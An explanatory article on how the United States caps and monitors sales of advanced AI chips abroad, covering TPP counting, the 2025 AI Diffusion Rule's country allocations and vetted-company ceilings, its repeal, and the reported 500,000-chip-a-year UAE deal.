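# Annual caps on AI chip sales to foreign data-centre campuses: how they are set and monitored

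## How chip exports are licensed and computing power is counted

A cap on AI chip sales is a government's limit on how many advanced AI processors, or how much total computing power, its companies may sell to a foreign buyer over a set period. The buyer may be a country, a company or a single campus, meaning a large site with one or more data centres. Planners usually measure a campus by its electric power, in gigawatts. The United States is the main government to set such caps, because American companies design most of the chips that foreign buyers want. Its best-known cap is a reported 500,000 chips a year for the United Arab Emirates (UAE). US officials have also written caps as allocations of computing power for whole countries, and as a share of what a seller ships at home. All of these caps work through ordinary export licensing.

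### Why governments control chips

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for training and running AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs). The core of AI computation is multiplying matrices, and GPUs suit this work because they do many of the multiplications in parallel (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*).

The basic case for limiting the quantity of chips exported, instead of banning sales outright, is that chips can be counted and matter mainly in bulk. Unlike algorithms and data, which cross borders as copies that customs officers cannot count, chips are shipped as physical goods. One accelerator has little strategic importance, while a frontier model requires many thousands working together. Accordingly, when the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, it said the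 rule targeted "large clusters" of advanced chips, along with the most advanced models themselves.

Del Sozzo and colleagues describe Nvidia's data-centre GPUs as by far the most widely used chips for AI, and find that AMD and Intel have narrowed the performance gap without threatening Nvidia's dominance. Nvidia relies on TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, to make its recent processors. A rule that binds a few firms therefore covers most of the world's supply, as long as buyers have no good alternative. Chinese companies can try to develop an alternative by designing their own chips and ordering them from foreign factories, but BIS now restricts this too.

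### Who needs a licence

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A BIS export licence allows a particular exporter to send particular goods to a particular recipient, usually with conditions.

The regulations sort AI chips by performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines the most tightly controlled class in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A chip belongs to this class if its total processing performance (TPP, explained below) is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance is high relative to its area. BIS did not change these technical parameters when it rewrote much of the system in November 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced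 Semiconductors* (2026).

Sellers of such chips now need a licence to export them to about 45 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), though some recipients are exempt. They also need one to supply a company anywhere in the world if its head office, or its ultimate parent's head office, is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The EAR list the embargoed countries as Country Group D:5, which includes China, Russia and Iran. A seller therefore needs a licence to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in Frankfurt, but may not need one to supply a German company there.

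In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule extended the licence requirement to every country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally withdrew the rule and added a licence requirement that depends on who will use a data centre's computing power over a network.

An export that needs a licence may still be approved. Under a presumption of approval, the default is to grant the licence unless officials find a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, the default is to refuse, and the applicant has to show why the sale should be an exception. Case-by-case review has no default. The June 2026 text of the regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Regional stability*, applied all three to shipments into China. High-bandwidth memory for a foreign-owned company operating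 in China had a presumption of approval, AI chips below certain performance limits could qualify for case-by-case review, and more powerful chips faced a presumption of denial.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved chips of the class of Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. BIS forecast in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) that it would receive about 100 more licence applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they don't expect to be refused.

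A cap can set the point at which the standard for reviewing licence applications changes. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS was to presume approval for most countries until its licences had used up the country's allocation, and to deny further applications after that.

Exporters apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a licence, and other departments may review the application. According to BIS's review procedures, the Department of Defense takes a particular interest in goods that the United States controls for "regional stability", the category that covers AI chips. Under BIS's confidentiality provision, information about licence applications is not made public unless senior Commerce officials approve its release. The public can read a cap in a published regulation, but may learn of a cap in a licence only from announcements and press reports.

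The EAR cover chips even after they leave the United States, including re-exports, which are shipments from one foreign country to another, and certain transfers within a foreign country. They also cover many goods that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims authority over a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of American technology or software, or of American-designed equipment, as Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains. A processor made in Taiwan can go into a server in Malaysia and on to Abu Dhabi without entering the United States, and BIS's rules can still apply at each step. BIS kept the worldwide scope of this rule for AI chips when it withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

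### Total processing performance

Chips differ so much in power that regulators need a common unit. The EAR use TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). The formula includes a 2 because the industry usually counts this as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies. A chip's total is the sum over all its processing units.

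Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832, more than three times the control threshold. Multiplying by bit length makes the score depend less on the number format. At 16 bits, an H100 performs half as many operations on numbers twice as long, so its score is the same.

Nvidia's newer B300, the processor in its GB300 systems, has a total processing performance (TPP) of roughly 54,000. This is its speed on 4-bit numbers, 13,500 trillion operations a second, multiplied by the bit length (13,500 × 4). One B300 thus has the computing power of about 3.4 H100s, so it counts as 3.4 H100-equivalents.

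The table applies the unit to two amounts that recur in US rules: the 790 million TPP that the AI Diffusion Rule allotted to most countries for 2025 to 2027, and the 12 million TPP threshold at which the November 2026 rule on remote access applies. The TPP figures are estimates from National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The H100-equivalents and the 790 million column are calculated from them by division.

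| Chip | Approximate TPP | H100-equivalents | Chips in 790 million TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 1.0 | 49,900 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 1.3 | 37,800 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 2.3 | 21,900 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 3.4 | 14,600 | 223 |

A country's three-year allocation of 790 million TPP equals about 50,000 H100s, and the 12 million TPP threshold equals about 750. It takes fewer current chips to reach these limits. Nvidia sells the B300 in racks of 72, and about 203 racks would use up the allocation, while four would cross the 12 million threshold.

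TPP is good enough for adding up quotas, but it is a rough guide to what a campus can do because it does not count memory. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 (first row of the table), although its memory is larger and faster. For many AI tasks, memory speed determines how much of its peak performance a chip can reach. BIS allowed for this in January 2026 by setting a ceiling on memory bandwidth alongside the TPP ceiling for chips bound for China. TPP may also overstate a new chip's advantage on work limited by memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double.

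### What a cap has to specify

A quota of 100,000 chips allows about 1.6 billion TPP if the buyer takes H100s and 5.4 billion if it takes B300s. If performance kept doubling every 1.43 years, a fixed annual number of top-end chips would provide more than four times as much computing power after three years. A chip quota is easy to announce and to check against an invoice, but the computing power it allows depends on Nvidia's product cycle. A quota set in TPP holds computing power steady, so the number of chips allowed falls as each chip becomes more powerful.

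Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that the computing demand of AI models doubles every 6 to 10 months, which is faster than chips improve. Unless it were revised, either kind of quota would therefore cover a shrinking share of the computing power a frontier developer uses.

A cap can be annual or cumulative. An annual quota renews each year, so the buyer's stock of chips can grow for as long as the arrangement lasts, and the parties need a rule on whether unused quota carries over. A cumulative cap limits the total since a starting date, so the buyer can take all of it in the first few months but then has to wait for a new allocation. The AI Diffusion Rule set cumulative allocations for countries, while a separate exemption allowed any one recipient 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, about 1,700 H100s, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion"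 Rulemaking* (2025).

A cap can apply to a country, a company or a site. Under a national cap, local and foreign firms compete for one pool of chips, and somebody has to divide it. Company caps avoid that problem but encourage buyers to create more subsidiaries, unless regulators trace ownership to the ultimate parent. A site cap suits a campus with a known design and power supply, though the operator can put more chips in another building and connect the two by network. Regulators can also combine these levels. In the 2025 scheme that Mondaq describes, some vetted companies could build data centres only in specified locations and up to a specified scale.

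Finally, regulators must decide when a chip counts towards a cap. Suppose BIS licenses 100,000 chips in December, the exporter has shipped 60,000 by April, and the campus has 40,000 running in June. Any of these could be the total, depending on whether regulators count licensed, shipped or installed chips. BIS can total licences from its own records, but a licence may never lead to a delivery. Shipments appear in exporters' and customs records. Only evidence from the site shows what operators have installed. The regulation in eCFR described country allocations as a permitted "cumulative installed base", but BIS was to measure progress by adding up the TPP it had licensed. For H200-class sales to China, by contrast, BIS compares computing power exported with computing power shipped to American customers.

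### Location, user and use

Checking whether chips are being used for the purpose the licence allows requires three facts beyond a correct count: the end location (where the chips are), the end user (who owns them or has access to them) and the end use (what that user does with them).

A chip's location and owner can match what was declared while its computing power goes to someone the United States would not let buy it. For example, a Malaysian data centre may keep every chip it bought, under the ownership its supplier declared, but rent most of them to such a company in Shanghai. For years, guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) left room for this. The agency had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), because the provider ships nothing to the customer, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government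 Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

Chips can be misused even when every user is acceptable. For example, a cloud customer with no Chinese ownership might rent chips to train a model for a Chinese company. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), reads the November 2026 rule as covering that arrangement if the exporter has reason to know of it.

An inspector can confirm where chips are, at least on the day of the visit, by matching serial numbers to racks. To identify who uses them, the inspector needs ownership records and the operator's customer files, and a customer may still use an intermediary to hide its identity. To determine what the chips are used for, the inspector would need information about the computations, which he or she cannot get by looking at running servers.

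## The AI Diffusion Rule: a three-year allocation for each country

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 is the most detailed quota system for AI chips that the United States has published. BIS set the unit (TPP), the period (2025 to 2027), an amount for each country, separate amounts for vetted companies, and the point at which a chip counted against a quota. BIS never enforced the rule, so nobody knows how the quotas would have worked, but their design is a useful baseline for the looser caps that followed.

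The AI Diffusion Rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It was an interim final rule, which an agency can put into effect while still collecting comments. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, and until January 2026 to meet some of the security requirements.

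### Why BIS limited sales to friendly countries

From 2022, BIS had tried to keep advanced chips out of China and certain other countries because it thought their militaries could use even a few. The 2025 rule dealt with large numbers of chips in the rest of the world. BIS's two main concerns were diversion and the training of frontier models. Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries in countries where no licence was needed. A worldwide licence requirement would let BIS see where chips were going and who was buying them. BIS also wanted clusters big enough to train frontier models to stay in countries where it thought theft and diversion were less likely.

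The rule also covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model. BIS required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced unpublished models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. This control depended on the chip quotas, because a foreign company that could import enough chips could train an equivalent model itself.

BIS acknowledged that the world could not get the full benefit of AI unless vetted foreign organisations could obtain large quantities of chips, and that American developers might need to build large clusters abroad. The rule therefore included several routes for obtaining chips, each with a different limit. It also placed no new restrictions on foreign customers who use American models over the internet without holding the weights.

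### Three groups of countries

The allied group consisted of the United States and 18 others: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS required that each member's government have measures against the diversion of advanced technology and that local conditions encourage firms to use AI in ways that served shared security interests.

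A company with its headquarters and its data centre in the allied group could buy chips without a licence or a quota if it signed a certification promising not to pass the chips to companies from outside the group or rent such companies enough computing power to train a model covered by the weight controls. For buyers receiving a total of 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s, the seller had to send the certification to BIS.

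BIS kept its presumption of denial, whatever the quantity, for Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) called these countries "prohibited" and the allied group "whitelisted".

The quotas applied to the middle group, which contained all other countries, including Brazil, India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland and the UAE.

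BIS considered both the buyer's headquarters and the chips' destination, and the two could conflict. If a Polish company wanted chips for a data centre in Germany, BIS was to presume approval under one provision because Germany was in the allied group. Another provision applied country allocations to companies headquartered outside that group, as Polish companies were. The regulation did not make clear whether the chips would count against any country's allocation, or whose.

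### The country allocation

Each middle-group country received an allocation of 790 million TPP in total for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. BIS did not adjust the allocation for population or the size of the economy, so India received the same amount as Iceland. Chips exported before 2025 did not count towards it.

The allocation covered all three years, with no yearly limits. Once a country had used it up, BIS was to deny further applications. The agency planned to review allocations every year with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense, but set no figures for after 2027.

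A government could get its country's allocation raised to up to double the standard amount, or 1.58 billion TPP (about 100,000 H100s), by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips. BIS created a list for countries that had given these assurances, but the list was empty when published. An exporter who wanted more than the standard allocation for a customer could use its licence application to name the foreign officials BIS should open talks with.

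BIS also tried to stop companies from reserving quota they did not need. Each application had to include a purchase order or an equivalent contract, which could be conditional on getting the licence, and BIS would generally license no more than the quantity ordered. Licences for these chips would normally last one year, compared with four years for most other goods.

### Small orders

Under the exception for small orders, each recipient outside the embargoed countries could receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year without a licence, provided its parent company was not from one of those countries either. That is about 1,700 H100s or about 500 B300s. These chips did not count towards the country's three-year allocation.

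BIS defined the recipient as the ultimate parent company that owned the chips, so a group could not multiply its limit by creating subsidiaries. The seller had to ship directly to the recipient, not through a distributor. It also had to obtain a certification that the order would not take the recipient over the limit, and send BIS a copy within 30 days of shipping. Sellers had to notify BIS in advance of any shipment of 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s), and recipients had to report when they reached the annual maximum.

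Small orders could still add up to more than a country's whole allocation. A recipient that used the full exception for three years would receive 80.7 million TPP, so ten unrelated recipients doing the same would receive 807 million, slightly above the allocation. BIS could tolerate this because its concern was large clusters, and 1,700 H100s a year is far below what frontier training requires. The exception would have worked less well if ten nominally separate owners had put their chips in one building.

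### Validated end users

Large data-centre companies could also obtain chips as validated end users, which are companies that BIS has vetted in advance and that do not need a licence for each shipment. BIS had opened this programme to data centres in October 2024. The new rule divided it into universal and national authorisations, and chips delivered under either did not count towards country allocations.

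**Universal validated end users.** Only companies with headquarters in the allied group could apply for this status. It allowed a company to build data centres anywhere outside the embargoed countries on the strength of a single authorisation. BIS limited these companies by share:

- at most 25% of the company's total AI computing power could be outside the allied group;
- at most 7% could be in any one country outside the group;
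- an American company also had to keep at least 50% in the United States.

The total included the chips of all parent and subsidiary companies. An American cloud company with the equivalent of one million H100s would have to keep at least 500,000 at home and could place up to 250,000 in middle-group countries, with no more than 70,000 in any one of them. Because of the 7% limit, it would need at least four such countries to use its full 25%. Yet 70,000 H100s is 40% more than a middle-group country's entire allocation, and the company's limit per country would rise as it bought more chips at home.

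**National validated end user** status was also open to companies from the middle group. Each authorisation covered one country, so a company that wanted data centres in India and Brazil needed two. BIS set a ceiling on the computing power each company could have installed in each country, and raised it every quarter. The table gives BIS's ceilings and the equivalent numbers of chips calculated from them.

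| Period | Ceiling per company per country (TPP) | Approximate number of H100s | Approximate number of B300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633,000,000 | 40,000 | 11,700 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949,500,000 | 60,000 | 17,600 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266,000,000 | 80,000 | 23,400 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 | 29,300 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899,000,000 | 120,000 | 35,200 |
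| 2026, second quarter | 2,690,250,000 | 170,000 | 49,800 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481,500,000 | 220,000 | 64,500 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 | 79,100 |
| 2027, all quarters | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 | 93,800 |

These figures are running totals, so a company with 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025 could add 20,000 under the next quarter's limit of 120,000. By 2027, one national validated end user could have more than six times the computing power that the country allocation allowed all ordinary licence holders combined.

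In return, both kinds of company had to secure their data centres to a US government standard for highly sensitive systems, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. BIS required server areas without windows, and either constant guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time at each site. The companies could have no ties to the militaries or intelligence services that BIS restricts, and had to show that they did not depend on advanced chips from Chinese suppliers. For national status, the guidelines also called for an arrangement between the company's government and the United States.

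### Where the numbers came from

BIS explained the ceilings for national validated end users more fully than the country allocation. It estimated how large a cluster a developer would need to train the most advanced models, and how fast that size would grow over three years. It then set the ceilings "approximately 12 months, or one generation, behind" those estimates. The ceiling of 270,000 H100s for the end of 2026 therefore implies that BIS expected a frontier developer to need a cluster of about that size at the end of 2025. The rule does not include the underlying forecasts.

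BIS seems to have chosen numbers of H100s and converted them to TPP. Each ceiling is an exact multiple of 15,825 TPP, which is almost exactly the score of one H100, and the multiples are the round numbers in the table. The ceiling rises by 20,000 H100s a quarter until early 2026, by 50,000 a quarter for the rest of that year, and by another 50,000 at the start of 2027, after which it stays flat. Any such schedule relies on a forecast of how quickly the frontier will move, and fixed ceilings become less suitable over time if the forecast is wrong.

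The 12-month lag also applied to each company rather than to the country as a whole, so three validated companies in one country could together have had 960,000 H100s by 2027. To deal with this, BIS relied on a separate rule about how the chips could be used. Without BIS's permission, a validated company could not train a model covered by the weight controls outside the allied group, or rent out chips for that purpose to a company from outside the group. It could run finished models for customers, and fine-tune an advanced model if this took no more than 25% of the computation used in the original training.

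BIS explained the purpose of the country allocation but not how it calculated the amount. The allocation was meant to let buyers develop "any AI models short of the frontier" while limiting the risk of diversion. BIS also said that the allocations would encourage companies to qualify as validated end users. The allocation of 790 million TPP was therefore partly an incentive, because a company that found it too small could get more by accepting American security conditions.

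### How BIS planned to keep count

BIS was to count chips towards a country's allocation when it licensed them, so applicants had to calculate the total TPP of each order and file a separate application for each country. Chips that owners lost, broke or resold were to stop counting. BIS would have needed reports from the owners to subtract those chips, but the provisions on country allocations did not create a procedure for such reports. They also did not cover buyers who let a licence expire unused. If BIS totalled its licences, as the text provided, the unused amount would still have counted towards the country's allocation.

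The documents were also inconsistent about how to count licences and when to start. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in its introduction to the rule, refers to totalling the licences issued "in a given calendar year", but the regulation itself has a cumulative total beginning in 2025. The introduction starts the count on 13 January, the rule's effective date, while *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the web page on which BIS promised to publish each country's running total, starts it on 1 January. An exporter could have worked around the 12-day difference, but a yearly count would have turned the three-year allocation into an annual one.

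The public dashboard was unusual because BIS normally keeps licensing information confidential. A buyer in Poland could have checked how much of the Polish allocation was left before signing a contract. BIS last updated the page on 15 January 2025, four months before companies had to comply with the rule.

BIS required much more of validated end users. Twice a year, they had to report the number and type of chips at each facility, including any received but not yet installed, and account for any they had lost, moved or sold. National validated end users also had to list their current customers. All validated end users had to keep records for five years and allow BIS to audit their records and sites. BIS would therefore have had evidence about these companies' installed chips and, to some extent, about who was using them, whereas for ordinary licence holders it would mainly have had its own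 licensing records.

### How a country could use up its allocation

Consider a middle-group country with three buyers, none of them a validated end user. In 2025, BIS licenses 20,000 H100s for a telecommunications company:

20,000 × 15,832 = 316.6 million TPP

In early 2026, it licenses 8,000 B300s for a cloud provider:

8,000 × 54,000 = 432 million TPP

The country has now used 748.6 million of its 790 million TPP, leaving 41.4 million. A research institute then applies for 1,500 B300s, which come to 81 million TPP. The remaining allocation covers only 765 of them. After that, BIS's policy is to deny applications for ordinary licences until the end of 2027.

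The institute could still get its chips. It could take 765 under a licence and, in the same year, another 498 under the exception for small orders, because the conditions of that exception counted only chips received under it. The last 237 could arrive in January, when the annual limit renewed. An institute that wanted 10,000 chips would instead have to qualify as a national validated end user, wait for its government to negotiate a higher allocation, or rent computing power from a company that already had chips.

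If the cloud provider became a national validated end user, its later purchases would count against its own ceiling. In the third quarter of 2026 it could have up to 3.48 billion TPP installed, more than four times the allocation that the country's other buyers had just exhausted. A country that reached its limit could therefore still have imported chips, but they would have gone mostly to small buyers and companies that BIS had vetted.

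### Objections to ranking countries

Some of the strongest criticism concerned which countries BIS put in the middle group. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster*, an export lawyer's commentary, points out that BIS left Iceland, Israel and much of the EU and Eastern Europe out of the allied group. Iceland and Poland, both excluded, are NATO members. BIS's criteria partly explain this, because a close military ally can still have weak controls on re-exports. But BIS did not explain any individual country's placement, so a government in the middle group could not tell what it would have to change to join the allied group.

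The ranking also divided the European Union, with only ten of its 27 members in the allied group. A data-centre company based in Germany could have bought as many chips as it wanted, while a competitor in Poland would have shared 790 million TPP with every other ordinary buyer in the country. Moving chips from Germany to Poland would have been a re-export under US law, even though the EU's single market has no customs checks between them. BIS would have had to rely largely on the German buyer's promise not to pass the chips on.

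BIS's general reply was that the middle group had several ways to get chips. Small buyers could use the annual exception, governments could negotiate a larger allocation, and large operators could become validated end users. The ceilings support this, since a validated Polish company could have had 320,000 H100s by 2027. For an operator of that size, the main obstacles would have been the cost of the security conditions and the need for Washington's approval. Mid-sized companies had more reason to complain, because they were too big for the exception and too small to justify a windowless, guarded data centre.

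Universal status was another source of inequality. An American cloud company could use it to build on a large scale in Poland or India, but a Polish or Indian company could not use it anywhere. BIS may have considered this a benefit, because it regarded American leadership as a security interest in itself. A middle-group government that wanted a domestic cloud industry would probably have disagreed.

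Chip designers and cloud companies warned that the rule's tight limits would help China by pushing customers towards Chinese suppliers, according to TechRound's *US Scraps Biden Rule That Limited AI Chip Exports*, which cites The Register. The Biden administration shared that worry, but the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presented the rule as a way to ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails". The conditions for validated end users fit that aim, since a company that wanted tens of thousands of American chips had to stop depending on Chinese ones.

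Which effect would have been stronger depends on how many competitive chips Chinese companies could have exported between 2025 and 2027. If they could have exported only a few, buyers would have had little choice but to accept the American terms. The risk of customers turning to Chinese chips was greatest among those who could not get validated status, because they faced the quota without the incentive to avoid Chinese equipment.

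American companies were divided over the rule. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* reports that several prominent technology firms criticised it for holding back American business without addressing the security problem, while other AI companies publicly supported it. Nvidia had the most sales to lose, and Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that it was among the opponents.

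### Non-enforcement and repeal

In January 2025, the law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) advised companies to prepare for the rule, on the grounds that the concerns behind it would also motivate Trump administration officials. Those officials did share the concerns, but on 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, including its quotas, and had told its enforcement officials not to apply it.

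The department called the rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) lists BIS's more specific reasons: the burden on industry, the harm to American innovation, and diplomatic friction with countries the rule had reduced to "second-tier" status. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, promised a "bold, inclusive strategy" for sharing American AI with trusted countries.

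On the same day, BIS also addressed the worry about Chinese suppliers by warning companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world risked violating US export rules. The administration began negotiating sales of American chips with individual governments. The reported figure for the UAE is 500,000 chips a year, ten times the number of H100s its allocation would have allowed over three years.

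The quotas remained in the regulations for another 18 months. BIS sent a final rule, which it had earlier described as a partial rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule, to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). Meanwhile, Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the department should have submitted its decision to Congress.

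The Commerce Department argued that it had only announced the start of a process. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) agreed about the planned rescission but not about the order to stop enforcement. That order applied to every exporter and was already final, so GAO concluded that it was a rule the department had to submit to Congress. GAO also noted that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect until the department finished rescinding it.

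BIS finally did so in its rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026. There the agency stated that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). BIS replaced the worldwide licence requirement with the narrower pre-2025 list of countries, as Morrison Foerster explain, and added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, all previously in the middle group, because of the risk of diversion.

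## The United Arab Emirates agreement: 500,000 chips a year

The Trump administration's agreement with the UAE in May 2025 was one of the first country-by-country deals that followed the AI Diffusion Rule. Under the reported terms, the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. That number comes from unnamed people who described a draft to reporters in the days around the signing, and it does not appear in either government's published documents on the deal.

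### How the deal came about

In 2023 the United States extended its chip controls to countries including the UAE, because officials worried that China could get chips through intermediaries. The main Emirati buyer was G42, an AI and cloud company in Abu Dhabi. The state investment fund Mubadala and the ruling family both own stakes in G42. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, so the company's interests are hard to separate from the government's.

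In March 2025 Sheikh Tahnoon travelled to Washington, partly to press for easier access to Nvidia chips. During the trip the UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, then spent several days in the UAE before President Trump's visit in May. On 13 May, Bloomberg's *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025) reported the main terms under discussion. The Commerce Department announced the same day that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

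According to their sources, the UAE could import 500,000 of the most advanced chips on the market each year until 2027. One fifth, or 100,000 a year, would go to G42, and the rest to US companies building data centres in the UAE. Two days later a Reuters report in Malay Mail, citing two unnamed sources, gave the same figures. It added that the arrangement would start in 2025 and last at least through 2027, possibly until 2030, and that Microsoft and Oracle were among the US companies that might take part. For every facility G42 built in the UAE, it would have to build a similar one in the United States.

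Both reports described a draft that could still change, and one of Reuters' sources said that opposition within the US government had grown over the previous day. The negotiators had left the definition of an "advanced AI chip" and the security requirements to a later working group. One source said that the numbers referred to the most advanced GPUs, which could mean Nvidia's Blackwell generation (the B200 and B300) or its successor, Rubin.

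It is also unclear whether the figure was a ceiling or a guarantee. Reuters described it as what the United States would allow, which suggests a ceiling. *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, called it a "guaranteed import quota". If BIS licensed only 50,000 chips in a year, it would still be honouring a ceiling, but the UAE would have grounds to complain if the figure was a guarantee. Either way, exporters still needed BIS licences to ship the chips in 2025.

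### What the official documents contain

The US and UAE presidents unveiled the project in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 10-square-mile AI campus with 5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, starting with a 1-gigawatt data centre. G42 would build the campus and operate it with several US companies. The computing power would be for US hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers, and the two governments would work together to check who the customers were.

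According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the UAE committed to "invest in, build, or finance" US data centres at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. It also agreed to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, with strong protections against the diversion of US technology. The US Department of Commerce's short summary, *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, adds that the governments would set up a working group within 30 days to carry out the agreement and monitor progress. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025), the UAE's ambassador in Washington promised regular audits, third-party validation and oversight by both governments.

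None of these texts contains a number of chips, an annual limit or the 20/80 split. The White House and Commerce statements did not mention giving the UAE greater access to advanced chips, as Reuters pointed out in KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. The next day, Trump said that the two countries had agreed on a path for the UAE to buy some of the most advanced AI chips, according to Nukta's *UAE and US agree on path for Abu Dhabi* (2025). BIS cited the May 2025 framework when it changed its rules for the UAE in July 2026, but that rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), sets no quantity either.

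The governments do not appear to have published the signed agreement, so it may contain a quota that outsiders have not seen, or the negotiators may have dropped the number before signing. Later writers often treated the number as settled. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), a report for the think tank CNAS, described the import of 500,000 chips a year as part of the deal. The research group Epoch AI read the reported export agreements as allowing "G42 and/or Oracle" to buy 100,000 chips a year. Neither source independently confirms that the signed agreement contains a quota.

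The Commerce Department has been more open about Qatar, another Gulf country. In November 2026 it announced that it had approved 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar, up to 200,000 of them for data centres owned by American companies, according to the Hindustan Times' *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026). Confidentiality alone therefore does not explain why the department has never given a total for the UAE.

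### The quota in H100-equivalents

Over the three years from 2025 to 2027, the reported quota comes to 1.5 million chips: 300,000 for G42 and 1.2 million for US companies. The AI Diffusion Rule had allotted the UAE 790 million TPP for the same three years, or about 50,000 H100s. Even if all 1.5 million chips were H100s, they would supply 30 times that amount. If they were B300s, the type planned for the campus, the total would be:

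1,500,000 × 54,000 = 81 billion TPP

This equals about 5.1 million H100s, or 103 times the allocation. With B200s, it would equal 3.4 million H100-equivalents, or 68 times the allocation. The computing power of a quota of 500,000 "advanced chips" can therefore vary by a factor of more than three, depending on how the working group defined the phrase.

These multiples exaggerate the change in policy, because G42 could also have applied to become a national validated end user, with a ceiling of 320,000 H100s by 2027. Hawkins and colleagues report that G42's share of the new deal would be between 1 million and 1.5 million H100-equivalents, around four times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let it buy. Their sources evidently used the ceiling for validated companies, since 1 million to 1.5 million is three to five times 320,000 but 20 to 30 times the country allocation. G42 might not have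 met the BIS security conditions required to reach that ceiling.

Dividing the same estimate by 300,000 chips gives 3.3 to 5 H100-equivalents per chip, which hints at which chips the negotiators meant. The B300, at 3.4, fits the low end. The high end requires a more powerful chip, such as one from the Rubin generation, or an agreement that lasts beyond 2027.

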